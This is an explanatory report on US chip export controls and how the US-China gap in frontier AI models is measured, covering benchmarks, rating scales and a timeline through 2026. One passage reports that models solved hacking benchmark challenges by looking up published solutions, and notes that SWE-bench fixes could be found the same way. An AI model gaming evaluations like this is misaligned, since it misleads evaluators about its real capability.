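# How China could overtake the United States in frontier AI despite export controls

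## What do the export controls forbid, and what would count as overtaking?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. The policy is based on the assumption that computing power (compute) determines who can build the best AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since the controls began, American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built most of them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have followed some months behind.

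The official reasons for the controls are military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes the rules, said it wanted to hinder uses such as weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. It also noted that China had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

### Why frontier models need so much compute

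A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter per token. Two make the prediction and four work out how to adjust the parameters.

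Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token with 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H100, an accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of AI) that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Training runs typically achieve about 40 per cent of that, so this run would occupy 10,000 H100s for 35 days.

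The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program or another model can score, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Most of the computing power goes into generating the attempts, because the model may write thousands of words in each one and need many attempts to solve a hard problem.

Before either stage, developers test ideas about data, model design and training methods on smaller models, and most of the ideas fail. Over a year, these experiments can use more compute than the final training run. After training, answering users takes about two operations per parameter for every token, and a popular product handles trillions of tokens. Serving users leaves fewer chips for research, but it also earns money to buy more.

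A developer short of chips can still put all of them into one good training run, but it then runs fewer experiments for its next model and serves fewer customers with the current one.

### What the United States controls

Accelerators are the best-known target of the controls, which also cover the tools used to make them. The most important of these tools are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, none of which may go to China, use a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print finer features. Finer features allow a more advanced process node, or generation of manufacturing. Nodes carry labels such as 7 nm and 5 nm, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits. The remaining target is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the accelerator and supplies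 data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle much of the time.

The rules require exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning exports outright, and the bureau announces beforehand how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", the exporter should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. Some of the largest changes since 2022 have altered this review policy but kept the licence requirement.

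The rules also cover goods that never enter the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced accelerators, so a law limited to American factories would not have covered them. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore claimed authority over foreign-made chips if the chips themselves, or the major components of the plant that makes them, are the direct product of certain American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory has such components.

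### The performance threshold and the rules of 2022 and 2023

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for accelerators that had a processing performance of 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The performance measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

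Multiplying by bit length keeps manufacturers from changing a chip's score by reporting its speed at a different bit length. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the product is about the same. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. Only "dense" arithmetic counts, which excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

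The H100's score is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit, and its links run at 900 gigabytes a second. The older A100's score is 312 × 16 = 4,992 and its links run at exactly 600, which suggests that the bureau based its limits on that chip. Both chips needed a licence, under a presumption of denial. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the originals but cut the links to 400. For about a year, Chinese developers could legally buy chips that calculated as fast as an H100.

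The 2022 rule also covered chip factories, requiring licences for certain advanced tools and for any American item going to a Chinese plant that makes logic chips at roughly 16 nm or below, or comparably advanced memory chips. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to support such plants. In 2023 Japan added its own controls, as did the Netherlands, home of the leading lithography company ASML.

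A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap that had allowed exports of the H800. It took effect on 17 November 2023, with a companion rule on tools. The main rule dropped the link speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. For slower chips, it introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It controlled chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 if their density reached 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density reached 3.2. Without a density test, a manufacturer could have sold many small, efficient chips that together matched a large one.

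Nvidia designed the H20 around these figures. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below 2,400. Dividing that by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, just below 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule? | Under the October 2023 rule? |
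|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

By this measure an H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's performance. But TPP counts only arithmetic, and the H20 has the same link speed as the H100 and somewhat faster memory. It is therefore poor for pretraining but fairly good for serving users, where moving data often takes longer than calculating. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, through a letter to Nvidia rather than a change to the formula.

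Since the 2023 rule, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has also needed a licence for advanced chips even if the office receiving them is in another country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The bureau repeated this in guidance issued in May 2026.

Announcing an export rule in advance encourages buyers to rush in orders before it takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the abrupt start of the 2022 controls by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts.

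### From memory controls to the rules of December 2026

Until late 2024, a Chinese company could still import HBM separately and attach it to a processor made in China. On 2 December 2024, the bureau began requiring a licence for HBM exports, with a threshold low enough to cover every type then in production. The same package added 24 types of chipmaking tool to the controls. It also placed 140 more organisations, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories, on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need special permission to supply.

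The Biden administration issued two further rules in its last week, in January 2025. One made it harder for Chinese designers to order chips from foreign factories by requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted accelerator unless they could show otherwise. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for accelerators and controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

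The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the control on chips. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau has reviewed license applications for some accelerators bound for China case by case, instead of with a presumption of denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but more and faster memory. Nvidia's later B200 does not qualify because its TPP is roughly 36,000.

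Under the licence conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, exports may not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. Even so, the threshold above which an application is almost certain to fail has risen from 4,800 to 21,000. Exporters now have some prospect of getting permission to sell China the class of chip that the original rule was meant to withhold.

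Ten months later the administration tightened the rules on remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips destined for any data centre in the world that provides a significant volume of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules have "AI", following an executive order on the wording.) It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

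"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000 at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. A cluster of that size would need about 15 months for the training run worked out above, so the threshold leaves room for small projects but little for a frontier model. According to the same analysis, rescinding the Diffusion Rule removes that rule's export classification for model weights.

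The United States has not relaxed its controls on chipmaking tools as it has for the H200, and Congress is considering tightening them. The MATCH Act would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allied countries restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools as tightly as the United States does, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. The bill's sponsors have tied it to the annual defence bill, which the Dutch trade minister thinks makes it much more likely to pass. It had not become law by 2 December 2026, when Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that Germany, France and three other countries were backing the Netherlands in opposing it.

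### Effective compute

The controls act on hardware, and hardware is only part of what a developer needs. A more useful quantity is effective compute:

effective compute = number of chips × speed of each × share of time usefully employed × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the product of the hardware terms, added up over the length of a project. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little physical compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method achieves with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 2 × 10²⁴, efficiency has doubled, which has the same effect on that result as having twice as many chips.

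Because the terms multiply, strength in one can offset weakness in another. Suppose a Chinese developer has half as many chips as an American rival, each half as fast, and keeps them equally busy. It has a quarter of the physical compute, so it needs four times the algorithmic efficiency to match its rival. If the American company then learns the same methods, the ratio falls back to a quarter. Algorithms are easier to copy than a stock of chips because a rival can learn them from a paper, so better algorithms can keep a developer ahead only as long as its rivals lack them.

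Most ways China might catch up raise one or more of these terms. Domestic factories add chips, and better process nodes make each one faster. Imports, licensed or smuggled, and machines rented abroad also add chips. Good memory, networks and software reduce the time chips sit idle. Skilled researchers find more efficient algorithms. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits the formula less neatly because it lets a developer acquire some of the capability that another company's compute produced. It also requires that a stronger model already exist.

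The formula has limits because an efficiency gain measured on small models may be smaller or larger on large ones, and a method that helps with mathematics may not help with translation. Effective compute alone also doesn't determine how good a model will be, since developers differ in their data and in how they divide their chips between research and serving customers.

### Four meanings of overtaking

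People who argue about whether China will overtake the United States in AI often have different events in mind.

In the least demanding sense, China overtakes the United States if a Chinese model tops the rankings for a time. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a strong Chinese release just before an American one could take first place for some weeks. That would show that Chinese developers had come very close, but it could happen without any change in the balance of effective compute.

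A lasting lead in the best models is a much stricter standard. The best Chinese model would have to stay ahead even after American developers released their next generation. Holding the lead for a year is a reasonable test, since that gives each leading company time for at least one major release.

China could also end up owning more total AI computing power than the United States. That total depends on the speed of the chips as well as their number, so a million slow accelerators may provide less than a few hundred thousand fast ones. A lead in computing power would make better models more likely but would not guarantee them. If hundreds of companies each held a small share, perhaps none could train a frontier model.

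Finally, China could lead in using AI across its economy, with more businesses, hospitals and government departments adopting it and benefiting more from it. This depends at least as much on prices, electricity, regulation and habit as on having the best model. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may spread widely even if it is several months behind the frontier. People who care mainly about economic growth may reasonably think this is the kind of lead that matters. Export controls affect it only indirectly, by limiting the chips available to run the models.

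Unless stated otherwise, "overtaking" from here on means taking a lasting lead in the best models. The controls on accelerators should make this kind of overtaking the hardest, if compute matters as much as the policy assumes.

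## How is the capability gap measured, and why do the measures disagree?

In spring 2026, published estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from two to eight months, and one prominent figure was 2.7 per cent. Some of the disagreement is superficial, because the estimates compare different models and use different units. Most of the rest comes from the choice of tests, especially whether developers could see them beforehand.

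### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. A week later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Two were not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a "semi-private" set of its puzzles that few outsiders have seen. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each solved. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a sample of the challenges.

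| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
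| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |

To combine such results, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

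σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures, giving the five domains equal weight.

Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their difference in capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of success on the same task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time,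 GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

A gap in points can be converted into months by comparing models' release dates. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also drew a trend line for each country, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and found the American line roughly eight months ahead.

The formula assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task, which the table shows is only approximately true. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but trailed it by 14 to 17 percentage points on the cyber challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

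### DeepSeek's own results

The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives more favourable results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, V4 Pro scored 80.6 per cent against 80.8 for Opus 4.6. Its rating on problems from Codeforces programming contests was 3,206, against 3,168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

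DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests but falls slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and infers a lag of about three to six months. The shorter, two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's numbers.

Both evaluators found a score of about 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They differ mostly over what to test. DeepSeek did not report results for any of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 the most, while CAISI gives those three half of the total weight. The cyber and abstract reasoning domains in the table have one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks has a fifth of the weight. PortBench has a tenth, and each mathematics contest has a fifteenth. Equal weights for all nine benchmarks would probably have put V4 Pro closer to Opus 4.6.

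CAISI's weighting is still reasonable. When every model scores above 90 per cent on a mathematics contest, the contest barely distinguishes between them, and someone worried about hacking or automated software work has good reason to emphasise the other tests. But no weighting is neutral, and a different reasonable choice could change the estimated gap by some months.

### The Arena score behind "2.7 per cent"

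Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Its evidence came from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the top American model, Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464.

Arena scores work like chess ratings. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes, leaving ties aside, is

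1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a lead of 39 points this gives 1/1.80, so voters should prefer the American model in about 56 per cent of comparisons, a small advantage.

The 2.7 per cent figure is the 39-point lead divided by the lower score, 1,464. It means very little because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and only differences between scores affect the predicted votes. If Arena had set its scale 1,000 points lower, the same two models would have scores of 503 and 464. The lead would then be 8.4 per cent, but voters would still prefer the American model 56 per cent of the time.

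The 39-point gap is more useful when converted into months of American progress. According to Stanford HAI, the leading American model's score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, gaining 39 points takes about five months. This conversion is rough because it uses only two dates, but it suggests that the Arena result is much closer to the other estimates than "effectively closed" implies.

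Arena also measures voters' preferences rather than the ability to solve hard problems. Many everyday questions do not need a frontier model, and voters choosing between two fluent answers may not notice a subtle mistake in one of them. Arena and CAISI both use a scale on which 400 points represents a factor of ten in the odds, but Arena's odds are of winning a vote and CAISI's are of completing a task, so a 39-point gap on Arena is not comparable to a 460-point gap on CAISI's scale. Singh and colleagues, whom Stanford HAI cites, argue that developers can privately test several variants of a model on Arena, and that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena.

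### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

No benchmark covers every model, because old tests become too easy to separate new models and nobody goes back to run old models on all the new tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links the tests using models that were run on several of them. If models A and B were both run on one test, and B and C on another, B's results allow a comparison of A with C. The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations.

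The formula resembles CAISI's but applies to a model's score on a whole benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term, α, is a slope that differs between benchmarks. It is large when all the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, because scores then rise from near zero to near 100 per cent over a short range of capability, and small when the tasks range from easy to very hard, because scores then rise slowly.

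Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Arena scores, only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time a person would need.

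The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. In their analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better. A single score can hide unevenness like that of V4 Pro, which is strong in mathematics but weaker on long practical tasks. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine what counts as an equal step.

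Epoch AI converted the gap from points to months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the open-weight model with the highest score so far, then found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a leading model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these fits.

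This rule is generous. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The best open-weight model in the data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was about five months behind under the stricter rule.

The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. The two models that fix the scale are 20 points apart and were released about 13.5 months apart, so the frontier gained about 1.5 points a month. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals between five and six months, which is closer to the stricter figure.

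Epoch and CAISI also compared different things. Epoch's estimate leaves out V4 Pro, which had no ECI score at the time of the analysis, and it compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. These two comparisons largely overlap, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones closed. In a separate comparison by country, which treats scores within 1 point as equal, Epoch found a very similar gap.

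### Public and private tests

Public benchmarks are easier to prepare for than private tests. Published questions can get into a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions, by trying many versions and keeping the changes that raise the score. Distillation may further inflate public benchmark scores if it passes on skill at familiar kinds of problems more readily than general ability.

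*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. In spring 2026, open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and about eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Repeating the analysis with only Chinese open models gave almost the same results for the period since mid-2024.

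The private figure may be somewhat too high. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty installations can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models. Testing more closed models than open ones also gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the comparison also depended on decisions about which thresholds were fair. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those decisions, and the human researchers overruled some of them.

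Even so, the difference between public and private tests explains much of the disagreement in spring 2026. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months, Epoch's of four to six and the five months implied by Arena rest mainly on public tests or voting, and they fall in or near the study's range for public tests. CAISI's estimate of eight months relies heavily on tests that DeepSeek did not report, and it falls in the range for private tests. The same split appeared in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, while UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier at hacking.

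### How far can CAISI's estimate be trusted?

CAISI has not released PortBench, which protects the test from tuning but leaves outsiders unable to check whether its tasks are sound and its scoring fair. CAISI is also an interested party. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export controls, and a large gap makes those controls look effective. In 2025 CAISI announced its results on earlier DeepSeek models under a headline about "shortcomings and risks" and warned of possible dangers to national security.

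CAISI's main defence is that it committed to the full set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped any on which V4 Pro did well. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out errors in running the model. These are good answers to a charge of manipulation, but an agency acting in good faith can still choose tests that happen to suit American models.

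*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides a partial check. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, a model five months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Together with the results on private benchmarks, this suggests that eight months is a reasonable estimate of the gap for long or unfamiliar tasks and too high for short, familiar ones.

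CAISI's cost comparison deserves less confidence. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. But CAISI had first excluded every American model that cost significantly more per token or performed significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini and made a large price difference unlikely. The comparison is a sensible way to estimate what a buyer would pay for an American model of similar ability, and the two models' capability scores of 749 and 800 support the match. It does not show how V4 Pro's costs compare with those of the better-known American models. UK AISI, using advertised prices, compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

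### What the measures leave out

The amount of text a model is allowed to write before answering can affect its score more than which model it is. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, V4 Pro scored 7.7 per cent without extended reasoning, 34.5 per cent at high effort and 37.7 per cent at maximum effort. The six Chinese and American models in DeepSeek's main comparison scored within 10 points of one another on the same test.

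A token limit can therefore lower the score of a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer. CAISI set such limits and gave every model the same supporting software. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored V4 Pro nearly 7 points lower than DeepSeek did, and Opus 4.6 about 2 points lower than the figure in DeepSeek's table. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and token limits. These may have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's. But when UK AISI raised its limit on short hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. UK AISI had not tried to find the best setup for the open models, though, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

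Internet access, by contrast, can inflate scores. In earlier tests, CAISI found that models had solved some hacking challenges by looking up published solutions. Models could do the same on SWE-bench Verified, because newer versions of the software being repaired already contain the fixes they are supposed to write.

Every estimate in months is also backward-looking, because it gives the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched. China may need more or less time than that to match today's best American model. If American progress speeds up, the capability gap can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

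Finally, these comparisons mostly cover models that the public can use, and developers do not always release their best. Epoch AI lists this as one reason its estimate may be too low. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in hacking ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. Chinese developers may hold models back too, so the size of the error is unknown. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor, so the models missing from these comparisons may affect who leads next.

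## How has the gap moved since 2022?

American companies have had the best models throughout the export controls, but their lead has fluctuated. It was longest after GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and fell to about four months when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Chinese developers fell further behind late that year, then came within weeks of the best public models on some rankings in July 2026. By December 2026 they were well behind again, at least on harder tests.

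### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek R1

Chinese companies already had some experience with language models when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. MiniMax, a start-up now near the top of the Chinese rankings, had released its first text model in April 2022 (范, 2026, *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*). GPT-4 then opened a wide lead over Chinese models. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 150 for GPT-5.

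Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by between four and fourteen months, with an average of seven. The fourteen-month gap must date from before R1, and was most likely the wait for a Chinese model as good as GPT-4.

A long lag in months can correspond to a small gap in capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, only about four points more than GPT-4, which was released fifteen months earlier. While the frontier moved that slowly, a developer four points behind was more than a year behind. In the first half of 2026, a gap of eight points equaled only five or six months. Chinese developers may therefore have cut the lag in months without getting any closer in points. However, the early scores are rough, and Epoch's range for the original GPT-4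 runs from 119 to 130.

Epoch's record for the period since 2023 does not support two much larger estimates of how far behind China started. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, estimates that the gap was two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months since, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) says China started "up to five years behind".

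DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.3 on the ECI. That is five points above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 and less than two below OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out eleven days after R1. The nearest American equivalent at R1's release was o1-preview, then four months old. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, calls R1 "efficient" and "near-frontier", which seems right relative to the models available that week. But OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024, which scored 146.8 when it came out in April 2025.

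### The slowdown in late 2025

In September 2025, CAISI published results for DeepSeek's R1, the May update to R1, and V3.1. The best American model it tested solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than V3.1, the strongest of the three. In December, CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release on 6 November. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of CAISI's tests.

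| Test | R1 (Jan.) | R1 update (May) | V3.1 (Aug.) | K2 Thinking (Nov.) | GPT-5 (Aug.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

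Chinese models improved a lot between January and August, especially at software repair. Progress from August to November was more mixed, with a large gain on CVE-Bench and none on Cybench. K2 Thinking beat GPT-5, which was three months older, on only one of CAISI's eight tests, a mathematics contest. It scored close to GPT-5 on science questions but more than 33 percentage points lower on Cybench.

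ECI scores also suggest that Chinese progress slowed. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, and later Chinese flagships showed no measurable improvement, with K2 Thinking at 145.1 in November and DeepSeek V3.2 at 144.6 in December. Over the same months, the best American score rose from 147.4 (xAI's Grok 4) to 154.0 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro), which widened the gap from about two points to almost nine.

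In January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, publicly warned that the gap might be widening. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that figures from Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent saw only a slim chance of catching up and cited the chip controls. Egypt Independent quotes Alibaba's Lin as saying that American companies were putting "massive compute" into research on the next generation while his side was "relatively stretched thin".

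The scores from the previous six months support what the speakers said, though one analyst suggested to Semafor that the speakers sounded gloomy because they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200.

### Kimi K3

In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while Epoch put the best open-weight models four to six months behind the best closed ones. Chinese developers then made two quick advances on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores, with a maximum of 100, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reported a score of 51 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June, against 44 for V4 Pro. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Artificial Analysis gave it 57, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All these scores come from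 the same version of the index, so the narrowing of the gap with Fable 5 from nine points to three in a month reflects real progress on its tests.

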